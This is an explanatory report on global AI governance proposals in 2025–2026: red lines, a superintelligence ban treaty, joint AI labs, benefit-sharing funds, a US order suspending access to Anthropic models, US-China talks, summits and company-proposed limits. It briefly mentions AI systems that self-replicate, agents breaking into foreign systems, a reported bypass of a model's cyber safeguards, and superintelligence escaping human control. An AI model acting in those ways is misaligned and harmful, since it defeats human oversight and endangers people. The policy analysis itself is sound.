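In September 2025 Maria Ressa, now the UN panel's other co-chair, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people signed it, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, with strong means of enforcement. The organisers suggested banning, for example, AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without human approval, but left the choice of limits to governments. The UN's Global Dialogue does not meet again until May 2027, so governments will almost certainly miss the deadline.

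A shorter statement followed in October 2025. According to Scher and colleagues, tens of thousands of people signed its call for a ban on building superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable. The 2015 summit on embryo editing set a similar condition but didn't say who would judge whether it had been met. The MIRI draft has a more specific scientific condition, which would require years of success in solving safety problems, but it leaves the decision to the Executive Council.

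Red lines could leave most AI development untouched, while a ban on superintelligence would forbid the stated goal of several leading companies. A government could consistently accept rules on AI in nuclear command and reject the ban. Red lines on particular uses would be easier to agree on than the ban but harder to monitor, since a forbidden use may need only a few chips and leave no sign outside the building.

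The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a system centred on the United Nations. The conference is based in Beijing, and Chinese researchers and companies, including Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, contributed heavily to the paper, although one of its two leaders is at Cambridge. The paper describes technology export controls as zero-sum thinking that makes countries less willing to cooperate, whereas Belfield would base his chip agreement on those same controls. Any plan that offers access to chips as a reward will have to overcome this disagreement, because it needs China's participation and China is the main target of the existing controls.

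### Objections and replies

Critics of a treaty doubt that anyone could verify it. Software is easy to hide and changes quickly, a military data centre may be closed to foreigners, and a country that obeyed the rules could fall behind one that secretly broke them. These critics think a weakly verified treaty is worse than none, because it would restrain only the countries that complied. The nuclear review cites a reply by Mauricio Baker, who studied nuclear arms control and argues that governments could reduce the problem to a level they have managed before if they concentrated on chips and developed the inspection methods in advance. His argument seems right for very large training runs, which need thousands of chips in one place or a few, but it does not apply to algorithms. The evidence from nuclear safeguards is also that inspectors do best with declared material.

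Others think a treaty is premature. No AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima has persuaded governments to act, and experts still disagree about the danger. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in limiting the spread of weapons. If AI is similar, drafting a treaty before the United States and China feel equally exposed is a waste of time, and limits written today may be outdated by the time anyone signs them. Scher and colleagues answer that delay makes control harder, because by then chips will have spread more widely, governments may have built secret data centres, and a dangerous model may already exist. They therefore propose starting with confidence-building and transparency and adding stricter rules later.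 The early steps are worth taking even if the full treaty never follows, because a register of large data centres would be useful under almost any later agreement.

The proposal would hold back a lot of useful AI. A cap at 10^24 operations would stop companies from training better general assistants, and the research ban would also block chips that use less electricity. People could lose medicines and scientific discoveries that more capable systems would have helped to find. The exemptions for medical and other specialised AI would avoid some of these losses, but for general systems the only defence is that the danger outweighs the loss. Scher and colleagues use a 10% chance of human extinction, which they say many experts consider about right. In one large survey they cite, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, so most gave less. Someone who accepts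 the 10% figure should be willing to give up a great deal to avoid extinction, but someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000 could reasonably prefer lighter rules.

Smaller countries may see these proposals as tools of the leading states. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would set the limits, approve the inspections and decide when the ban ends. Under Belfield's plan, the countries that control the chip supply would decide who may buy. Defenders can point out that the MIRI draft is fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in one respect, because the United States and China would be under the same caps as everyone else. But the models that companies had already trained would stay in use, and other countries would be forbidden to catch up. Between 50 and 100 of these models exceeded the cap by mid-2025, and American and Chinese developers made most of the leading ones. Other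 countries might still accept this if they believed the danger was real, as most accepted the nuclear treaty, but they would probably want seats on the Council and a guaranteed share of the benefits in return.

The last objection is that the powers needed to prevent superintelligence could be abused. Governments would keep lists of AI researchers, place auditors in companies and perhaps be able to switch off chips remotely. An authoritarian government could use the same powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built a superintelligence and kept it under control could put between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology ever made. That worry is serious, but it assumes that someone would manage to control such a system, which they think unlikely. They are also comparing a certain and immediate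 increase in surveillance with a danger that depends on how soon superintelligence arrives. Limiting inspections to large data centres would avoid much of the surveillance, but it would mean giving up the research ban, which is most of the reason to expect the treaty to hold for decades.

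## Joint AI laboratories and plans to share AI's benefits

A treaty against superintelligence would restrict what companies can build. Other proposals would have governments build AI together, often under the label "CERN for AI", or share some of its gains with countries that have no AI industry. These two ideas overlap because a laboratory owned by many states could share its results with all of them.

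### How CERN works

CERN is a particle physics laboratory near Geneva. European governments founded it in the 1950s, when none of them could easily afford the largest particle accelerators alone. According to CERN's *The convention is complete*, the negotiators finished their draft treaty within the 18-month deadline, and all twelve countries approved it. CERN now has 25 member states.

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives each member one vote on the governing Council. Most decisions need a simple majority and the budget needs two-thirds, but admitting a new member requires unanimity. Members contribute in proportion to their net national income, averaged over three years, and the Council can reduce a poorer country's contribution. Germany pays about a fifth of the total but has only one of the 25 votes. A country that joins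 late also pays towards equipment the others have already bought, which lowers the other members' contributions, so countries gain little by waiting for others to pay first.

CERN may not do military work, and it must publish its results or make them generally available. Its staff may not take instructions from any government. In 1993, CERN released free of charge the software for the World Wide Web, which one of its scientists had invented there.

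The convention lets members withhold information if they think sharing it would harm their security. This exception causes few problems in particle physics, because discoveries such as the Higgs boson can't be used to make weapons or profitable products. Governments in a joint AI laboratory would often have reason to use such an exception.

### What a "CERN for AI" could mean

The most modest version of a joint AI laboratory is a public research facility where universities and small companies share computers, data and engineers that they could not afford individually. A safety laboratory, like the AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues describe, would study how to test and control advanced models without trying to build the strongest one.

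The most ambitious version is a single joint developer, such as the Multinational AGI Consortium that Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023. It would be the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on such development by everyone else. The consortium closely resembles the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, which would have had a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work.

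CERN spends about 1.3 billion Swiss francs a year, or roughly $1.6 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, which equals CERN's yearly budget about every 19 hours. The $725 billion total comes from a count that Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results.

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, presented a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, most of it from private investors. The plan included €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing centres that she compared to a CERN for AI. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) lists the €200 billion among several recent announcements and warns that some of them had no clear source of funding, but does not specify which.

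The EU has funded smaller projects. By late 2025, it and its member states had chosen 19 "AI factories", public supercomputing centres open to researchers and start-ups. In November 2025 the EU launched a pilot called RAISE, which grew out of von der Leyen's promise to pool European AI research as CERN pools physics research. The pilot received €107 million, about as much as the four American companies planned to spend every hour and a half. The AI factories and RAISE are public research facilities, and neither is a joint developer of frontier AI.

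### Money, secrets and one more racer

It is hard to imagine a joint frontier developer matching the companies on anything like CERN's budget. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank that supports the idea, estimated that the first three years would cost roughly €30–35 billion. That is about €10–12 billion a year, roughly eight times CERN's yearly spending but under 2% of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026. The gap matters less for the other versions. Much of the companies' spending pays for serving customers, and a safety laboratory needs access to strong models more than it needs to train its own, though it would depend on the companies for that access.

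CERN's duty to publish would also cause problems for a joint AI laboratory. If the laboratory published everything about a frontier model, any army or criminal group could use the methods. Keeping them secret would lead members to argue over access and remove much of the benefit to poorer members. Supporters suggest publishing safety research while restricting access to the models themselves. This is sensible, but the line is hard to draw because some research improves both safety and capabilities. For example, researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make AI do what people want, but it also helped turn language models into commercial products.

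Critics add that a public developer would be one more competitor in the race. Supporters of a European laboratory answer that the race is happening anyway and that governments with their own strong models would have more say in it. This is a good argument that the laboratory would serve Europe's interests, but a weak one that it would improve safety. The joint developer proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues would avoid adding a competitor because all other developers would have to stop, but this would require a treaty nearly as strict as MIRI's and just as hard to verify.

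A single developer would also concentrate enormous power in whoever controlled it. Its defenders reply that many governments watching one another are safer than one chief executive, but whether they are depends on the voting rule. The United States is very unlikely to put its best AI under a council where it has one vote among dozens. MacAskill and Hadshar have suggested modelling the project instead on Intelsat, a satellite organisation founded in 1964, whose members had votes in proportion to their investment. The American member started with about 61% of the votes. Weighted votes might bring the United States in, but other members would then be buying a share of the income and very little control. Of the three versions, the safety laboratory seems the best use of a CERN-sized budget, because it does not have to outpace other AI developers or stop them from competing.

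### Five things to share

A country can gain from AI without owning part of a laboratory. *Democratising AI* (2023) distinguishes wider use of AI from wider participation in developing it, sharing its profits, and governing it. Existing programmes offer at least five different things.

| What people get | Example | Who pays | Delivered by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Apertus, an open Swiss language model | Swiss public research institutions | Two versions, free to download since September 2025, trained on text in over 1,000 languages |
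| Computing power | IndiaAI Mission | The Indian government | About 38,000 chips that Indian researchers and start-ups can rent at subsidised prices |
| Money | A Global Fund for AI | Any government, foundation or company that volunteers | No known payments |
| Skills | The UN's network for AI capacity-building | Apparently the countries that nominate the centres | 27 centres in five regions |
| A say in design | A 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | Anthropic | A test model trained on principles that about 1,000 Americans helped write |

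Having one of these does not make up for lacking the others. Anyone can download Apertus, but it is much weaker than the leading commercial models, and a user still needs a computer and an internet connection. A third of humanity is offline, according to the UN Secretary-General (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026). India, a developing country, has a large public chip programme, but it mainly helps Indians. The 2023 experiment let ordinary people influence a model's rules, but only people in the United States took part, and Anthropic decided what to do with the result.

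### A UN fund in search of donors

A UN advisory body proposed a Global Fund for AI in 2024. Governments then asked for a study of how to pay for it, which they received in July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*.

The United Nations study sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". Countries in the lowest two tiers can hardly borrow from private investors for AI projects because the expected returns are too low. The fund would give the poorest tier a "minimum irreducible" capacity in skills, computing power, data and models, along with a national strategy. In 2024, 59% of all UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no such strategy.

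The initial budget would be $1 billion to $3 billion, enough to move a first group of countries up one tier in two to four years. The study counts 92 vulnerable countries, including the least developed, the landlocked and small island states. Split equally among them, $3 billion would give each about $33 million. At the price MIRI gives, that would buy roughly 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with nothing left for electricity or staff. That many chips would be enough to adapt existing models but not to train a frontier model.

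All the suggested sources are voluntary:

- grants from governments and foundations
- donations from technology platforms of 0.01–0.05% of the value of relevant transactions
- small donations from exchanges that trade digital assets such as cryptocurrencies
- loans from development banks alongside the fund's grants
- bonds that donors repay over many years
- cancelled debt, if the debtor country spends an equivalent sum on AI

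Raising $3 billion would require donations of 0.05% on $6 trillion of transactions, or 0.01% on $30 trillion. If the five largest American technology companies gave 0.05% of their revenue, they would raise about $1 billion a year. The study compares the idea to a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006. But in France, the largest contributor, the law requires passengers to pay the charge. A voluntary scheme would be much more like the Cali Fund, which large companies have ignored.

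The bonds copy a scheme that nearly doubled the vaccine alliance Gavi's funding in its first five years. Donors sign binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds against them, so the money is available at once. If donors pledged $100 million a year for 15 years and investors wanted 4% interest, the fund could spend about $1.1 billion immediately, and the donors would pay $1.5 billion in total. Borrowing makes less sense for AI chips than for vaccines, because a child vaccinated now is protected for years, while chips may be outdated after five years, when donors are still paying for them. Training teachers and engineers would be a better use of borrowed money.

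The fund would release money as countries met agreed targets, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. The Global Fund has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, so the method can work on a large scale. But the countries an AI fund is meant for have the fewest trained officials, and may miss their targets as a result.

According to the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres had already promised to consult governments and possible donors and to offer ideas such as computing credits and fellowships. At India's AI summit in February 2026, he set a target of $3 billion for the fund and said this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, the United Nations reported. Only the very largest companies have enough revenue for that comparison to hold. On 1 July he promised further proposals to help countries build AI capacity and "share in its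 rewards" (United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026)). Later that month he said recommendations for the fund would come soon.

By 23 November the UN Secretary-General had proposed the fund, and the capacity-building network had grown from just over 20 centres to 27, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to raise the money for it.

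### Ten per cent of a fortune

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) suggests funding benefit-sharing with donations from AI companies that become extraordinarily rich. A company would promise in advance to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative advance in AI could explain them. Companies would calculate the donation in brackets, as with an income tax, but the brackets would be set as shares of world output so that inflation and ordinary growth do not trigger payments.

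| Profits as a share of world output | Share owed on profits in this bracket |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company with profits equal to 2% of world output would owe nothing on the first 0.1%, then 1% on the next 0.9 percentage points and 20% on the last percentage point:

(0.9% × 0.01) + (1% × 0.20) = 0.209% of world output

This is 10.45% of the company's profits. If world output is $120 trillion, the company earns $2.4 trillion and owes about $251 billion a year, more than 80 times the target for the UN fund. The clause would raise far less at today's profit levels. A company earning $200 billion would owe 1% of the $80 billion above the first bracket, or $800 million.

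O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American company law would allow such a promise, because courts judge a donation by its expected cost when directors make it. In their example, a company has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, and the promise costs it about $650 million in expected present value. The largest corporate cash donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead, gave $414 million in that year alone. But at a 10% chance of success, the expected cost would be $6.5 billion, and investors would have more reason to object. The promise is therefore easiest to make before anyone takes a company's prospects seriously, and the leading AI companies are already past that point.

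No company is known to have signed the clause, which is a proposal for a voluntary contract, and no institution exists to collect or distribute the money. A company that signed alone would be promising to give away money that its rivals could keep. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, which capped investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to the non-profit that controlled the company. It dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring, and the non-profit received about a quarter of the shares instead.

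Some critics would tax the profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but point out that an American tax would mostly pay for American programmes, whereas the clause could send money abroad. They also worry that companies would use accounting tricks to avoid paying. Even without such tricks, a company that reinvests everything it earns might show little profit for years, and would owe nothing while its power grew.

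### Eighteen days without access

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which showed how quickly access to AI can end. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. Americans were still allowed to use the models, but Anthropic switched them off for every customer to be sure of complying, presumably because it could not check everyone's citizenship. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular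 frontier model.

The government feared that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks. MLex (2026) reports that the concern came from Amazon researchers who had found a way to do so. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It said that applying a similar standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this account, and outsiders cannot easily check it against the government's, because even the company says it received only verbal evidence.

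After two weeks, the Commerce Department let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for future models and report malicious use. The department can reimpose the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide, but Mythos 5 was at first cleared only for organisations in the United States, and Anthropic had to coordinate any wider access with the government. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it was unclear what the company had changed to meet the department's concerns, especially about access by foreign nationals.

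Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to develop its own AI. Their objection was reasonable even if the security concern was justified. The order restricted access by citizenship, a crude measure of who is dangerous, so a hospital in Kenya lost access along with a hacker in Moscow. Checking individual users and watching for attacks would exclude fewer harmless people, but it costs more, and a government that distrusts the safeguards has little reason to wait for such a system.

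Countries that download a model's weights can't be cut off from it, but nobody can recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous. A compromise could follow the example of the IAEA's uranium bank in Kazakhstan, where a country that complies with its safeguards agreement can buy reactor fuel if its usual supplier cuts it off for political reasons. For AI, several governments could host a model under common security rules and promise not to cut off compliant countries. Each additional host would create another place from which the model could be stolen, so the arrangement would suit good models better than the most dangerous ones.

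### Duty, bargain or trade

Many developing countries believe they are owed a share of AI's benefits. Equitable access was a major theme of the UN General Assembly's debate in September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In a message quoted in Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, the co-chairs of the UN panel warn that "Concentration of capability is becoming concentration of political power." *Democratising AI* gives another reason for sharing the benefits, which is that AI companies profit from text and images that people produced over centuries. That argument would favour people whose languages dominate the training data, so it does not support large payments to the poorest countries. O'Keefe and colleagues make a better case for those countries by arguing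 that all of humanity bears the risks of advanced AI while a few companies may collect the profits.

Others see sharing as a way to win cooperation on safety, as nuclear technology was offered to countries that gave up the bomb. A government that accepted inspections could get models or chips in return. At a UN summit in Barbados in November 2026, President Macron of France proposed making market access conditional on companies agreeing to a set of safety principles, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Offers of access have a limited reach, however, because the United States and China have the most dangerous projects and don't need anyone else's models, and the countries that need help have little dangerous work to give up. A bargain with those countries could still stop developers from moving to places without rules, and it would matter more as chips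 spread.

The American government and many companies expect trade to spread most of AI's benefits. Since July 2025, the United States has promoted packages of American chips, models and services for sale abroad. At the Barbados summit, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that AI needed to spread faster in the global South. Open models from Chinese companies already reach many countries, free of charge. Trade and open models have spread the use of AI further than any UN programme has. They do much less for people without electricity or an internet connection, or for speakers of languages with few paying customers. Buying a model also doesn't give a regulator in a poor country the ability to test it. Even a $1 billion fund could make a real difference in these areas.

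## Great-power talks, summits and coalitions on AI

Any willing donor can give money to poorer countries, but limits on frontier AI only work if the countries and companies that build it accept them. Few countries and companies do build it, since the United States and China have most of the computing power in large AI clusters and produce most of the notable models. Governments have therefore tried working in smaller groups alongside the UN, and the companies have started to propose their own limits.

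### Why fewer parties might agree

Suppose every developer would prefer a joint pause to a race, but fears being the only one to pause. On an invented scale, a joint pause is worth 4 to each developer. Racing is worth 3 if all the others pause and 2 if they don't, and pausing while someone else races is worth nothing. If Q is the chance that all the others pause, a developer does better by pausing when

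4Q > 3Q + 2(1 − Q)

which means that Q must be above two-thirds. With a single rival, a developer needs to be 67% confident that the rival will pause. With five rivals who decide independently, it needs to be 92% confident about each of them, and with twenty, 98%. Inspections would raise that confidence, and two parties are easier to inspect than twenty.

The result depends on the first assumption. If racing alone were worth 5, more than a joint pause, pausing would not be the better choice, however confident a government was that the other would pause. Much of the disagreement about American and Chinese intentions is about whether the two governments prefer racing alone to a joint pause.

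Small groups of countries have started larger treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves, and about two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. But a two-country limit on AI would need more members fairly soon. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, an estimate MIRI's researchers cite, a developer with a tenth of the computing power used for today's best model could match that model in about two years.

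The objection to small groups is that the countries outside them also bear the risk. The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's people. If each government counts only harm to its own citizens, together they ignore about four-fifths of the damage a global catastrophe would do. They could also agree on terms that mainly stop others from catching up. Defenders reply that outsiders would be worse off with no agreement. This is a good defence if the two countries limit only themselves, but it is much weaker if they limit everybody else.

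### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026. China's commerce ministry called this their first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). But officials from the two countries had already met to discuss it in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden.

President Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for incidents. The next exchange would take place by November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both points but used the term AI. President Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence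 sound fake, so the name does not mean the dialogue covers only systems far beyond human ability.

Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had discussed out-of-control AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the news site Arab48. A channel between the two governments could help with both. If an agent being tested by a Californian company broke into a Chinese power company's computers, Chinese officials would want to know within hours whether it was an accident or an attack, and American officials would have to get the answer from the Californian company.

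The White House document does not specify how the channel works, which agencies run it or which incidents qualify, Arab48 reports. When the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, they published details down to the teletype machines and the route of the cable. But a hotline only helps if both sides are willing to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon.

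The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff (2026), Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". In Xinhua's more general account, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Neither account is an agreed text, so it is unclear whether China accepts Bessent's version.

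Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version also covers conventional war. But he did not define "major", and an officer who approves a new target every few seconds would still count as "involved". Compliance would be very hard to check, because the same drone may need only a change in a software setting to fire without a person's approval.

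Neither the US nor China has accepted any slowing of AI development. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that "That is China's position also", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi was more cautious and spoke of a responsibility to develop AI for good and keep it under human control. In those remarks, he neither endorsed Trump's wording nor offered to slow down.

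The United States is trying to slow China. Bessent said after Shenzhen that it would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei (2026), welcomes the incident channel and wants more coordination with China on safety, but he would also keep the export controls. One can defend this combination on security grounds, but it makes a joint slowdown harder to negotiate, because China would be accepting a slower pace from a government that is already holding it back.

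### From Bletchley to Geneva

A separate series of summits began in Britain in 2023. Host governments invite countries and companies and ask them to endorse a non-binding text.

| Summit | Countries endorsing the main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28, plus the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27, plus the EU | Yes | No |
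| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 | Yes | Yes |

The summits' official names reflect their changing aims. Bletchley hosted the AI Safety Summit, Paris the AI Action Summit and New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. The Bletchley Declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. By the New Delhi summit, the emphasis had shifted to development and wider access to AI.

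The most specific safety promises at the AI summits came from companies. In Seoul, 16 of them, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to define the levels at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Each company sets its own levels, and the summit did not set up a body to check them.

In Paris, Vice-President JD Vance warned against paralysing AI with regulation, and the United States refused to sign a text on inclusive and sustainable AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Britain did not sign either, but for nearly the opposite reason. Its government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security enough.

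The number of endorsements roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, partly because the hosts tried to bring in developing countries, which had good reason to want access to AI on the agenda. It also helped that the texts committed endorsers to very little. The summits have been useful for bringing ministers and company heads together, but they have not produced a limit that any government must enforce.

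Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, a month after the UN's dialogue meets in New York. Supporters of stricter rules hope to make safety the focus of the summit series again.

### A compact in Manchester

The G20 consists of 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union, which together have about two-thirds of the world's people. It includes both AI powers and is small enough to negotiate in, but its hosts for 2026 and 2027 want opposite things from it.

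The United States holds the presidency for 2026. Stan reports that before a meeting in North Carolina on 1 September, a White House official said Washington would ask members not to create new institutions for governing AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia attended in person, which is unusual for a meeting between governments. Canada signalled it would argue for public trust and safety as well as innovation.

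The request conflicts less with the Chinese dialogue than it seems to, because talks with Beijing create a place to exchange information but no body that could write rules for American companies. Trump put his view more bluntly in September, when he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to La Nación's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Even if one president has good judgment, the next may not, and a dangerous model could come from another country.

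The G20 leaders' summit is due in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, and delegations from 34 countries are expected, according to MyPortal's *Δεν προσκαλούν τους επικεφαλής του ΔΝΤ και της Παγκόσμιας Τράπεζας στη G20*. Washington wants a narrower overall agenda for the group and has not invited the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

Britain takes over for 2027. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at its summit there in November 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* lists the principles behind his approach:

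- human control
- transparency
- independent verification of how AI is developed
- the greatest possible benefits

Trump and Xi have both endorsed some form of human control, and no government opposes benefits. Verification is more demanding because outsiders would need access to companies' unreleased models and records. Burnham has not said who would check them or what would happen to a company that refused access.

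He based his warning on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Its staff believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee them. They also found no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems. Few governments could check this for themselves. The institute's American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget.

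The G20 normally works by consensus, so the compact needs American consent or an exception. There is a precedent from November 2025, when the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit and the other members adopted a declaration over its objections. They could do so again, but the United States hosts most frontier developers, so a compact without it would check very few of them. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) supports British leadership and likewise concludes that the plan needs both the United States and China. Burnham himself has said the world can't wait until the summit to act.

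### Customers as regulators

Countries without frontier AI developers can still set conditions for selling AI in their markets. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a plan by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa, EU members and others to act together. They would let a company sell AI in their markets only if its models had passed pre-release tests and independent audits. The countries would also share laboratories and report incidents to one another. LaForge and Orr want them to agree on this agenda, and on red lines for frontier AI, before the Geneva summit. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a related call for coordination and an international AI agency.

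The plan depends on the size of the combined market. Suppose tests, audits and delays cost a company $3 billion a year. The company would leave a country where it makes $2 billion in profit rather than comply, but complying would be worthwhile to keep $30 billion in profit from a coalition. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban relied on a similar threat of losing market access.

However, refusing the best AI is harder than refusing a dangerous chemical, because hospitals, banks and software firms in the coalition would lose a tool that their foreign competitors still had. Each government would be tempted to make an exception. The United States could also retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

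Conditions on market access also do little to control models that anyone can download for free, including many Chinese ones. They normally apply to products on sale, but some of the worst risks arise earlier, when a company trains a model or uses it internally to build the next one. The coalition could require audits of this internal work before a company can sell anything in its markets, much as countries refuse flights from states with poor aviation oversight. This would be the most valuable version of the plan, but probably also the one American officials would resist most. Even the modest version would give these countries their own test results, so they would no longer have to rely on the developers' results.

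China offers developing countries another group to join. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Xi promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn. The offer appeals to governments that had no part in the early Western texts on AI, and Chinese companies have open models to share. But the organization would be poorly suited to restraining frontier AI, because American developers would be unlikely to admit inspectors from a body based in Shanghai, and its control over Chinese developers would depend on Beijing.

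### Limits proposed by the companies

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on what the companies may build.

Employees have pressed for more, including in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei called for slower progress in a mid-September essay and proposed legislation on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the proposals would require companies to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally, and would let the government block models that failed independent tests. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access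 similar to employees'. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

He also suggests possibly requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Adding this wait to a six-month development cycle would cut a company's pace by a quarter to a third, but if AI had shortened the cycle to one month, the same wait would cut the pace by two-thirds to three-quarters. The rule would therefore restrain a company most when AI was speeding up its own development, which is when people would have the least time to notice a problem.

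Amodei still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Representative Greg Casar disagrees, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Both proposals are for American law, so neither would restrain a Chinese company.

OpenAI published its own plan, *People must remain in control of the future*, hours after Amodei's. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". They think even a system that shared human intentions could escape control if it far exceeded human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold, and the first test would be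 whether they could still monitor what a model was doing.

OpenAI has a commercial reason to want common rules, because it risks losing ground to rivals if it pauses alone. It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control. This is a strong statement, but OpenAI itself would judge when that point had come.

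OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. If a model gives the correct next pieces of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

(1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

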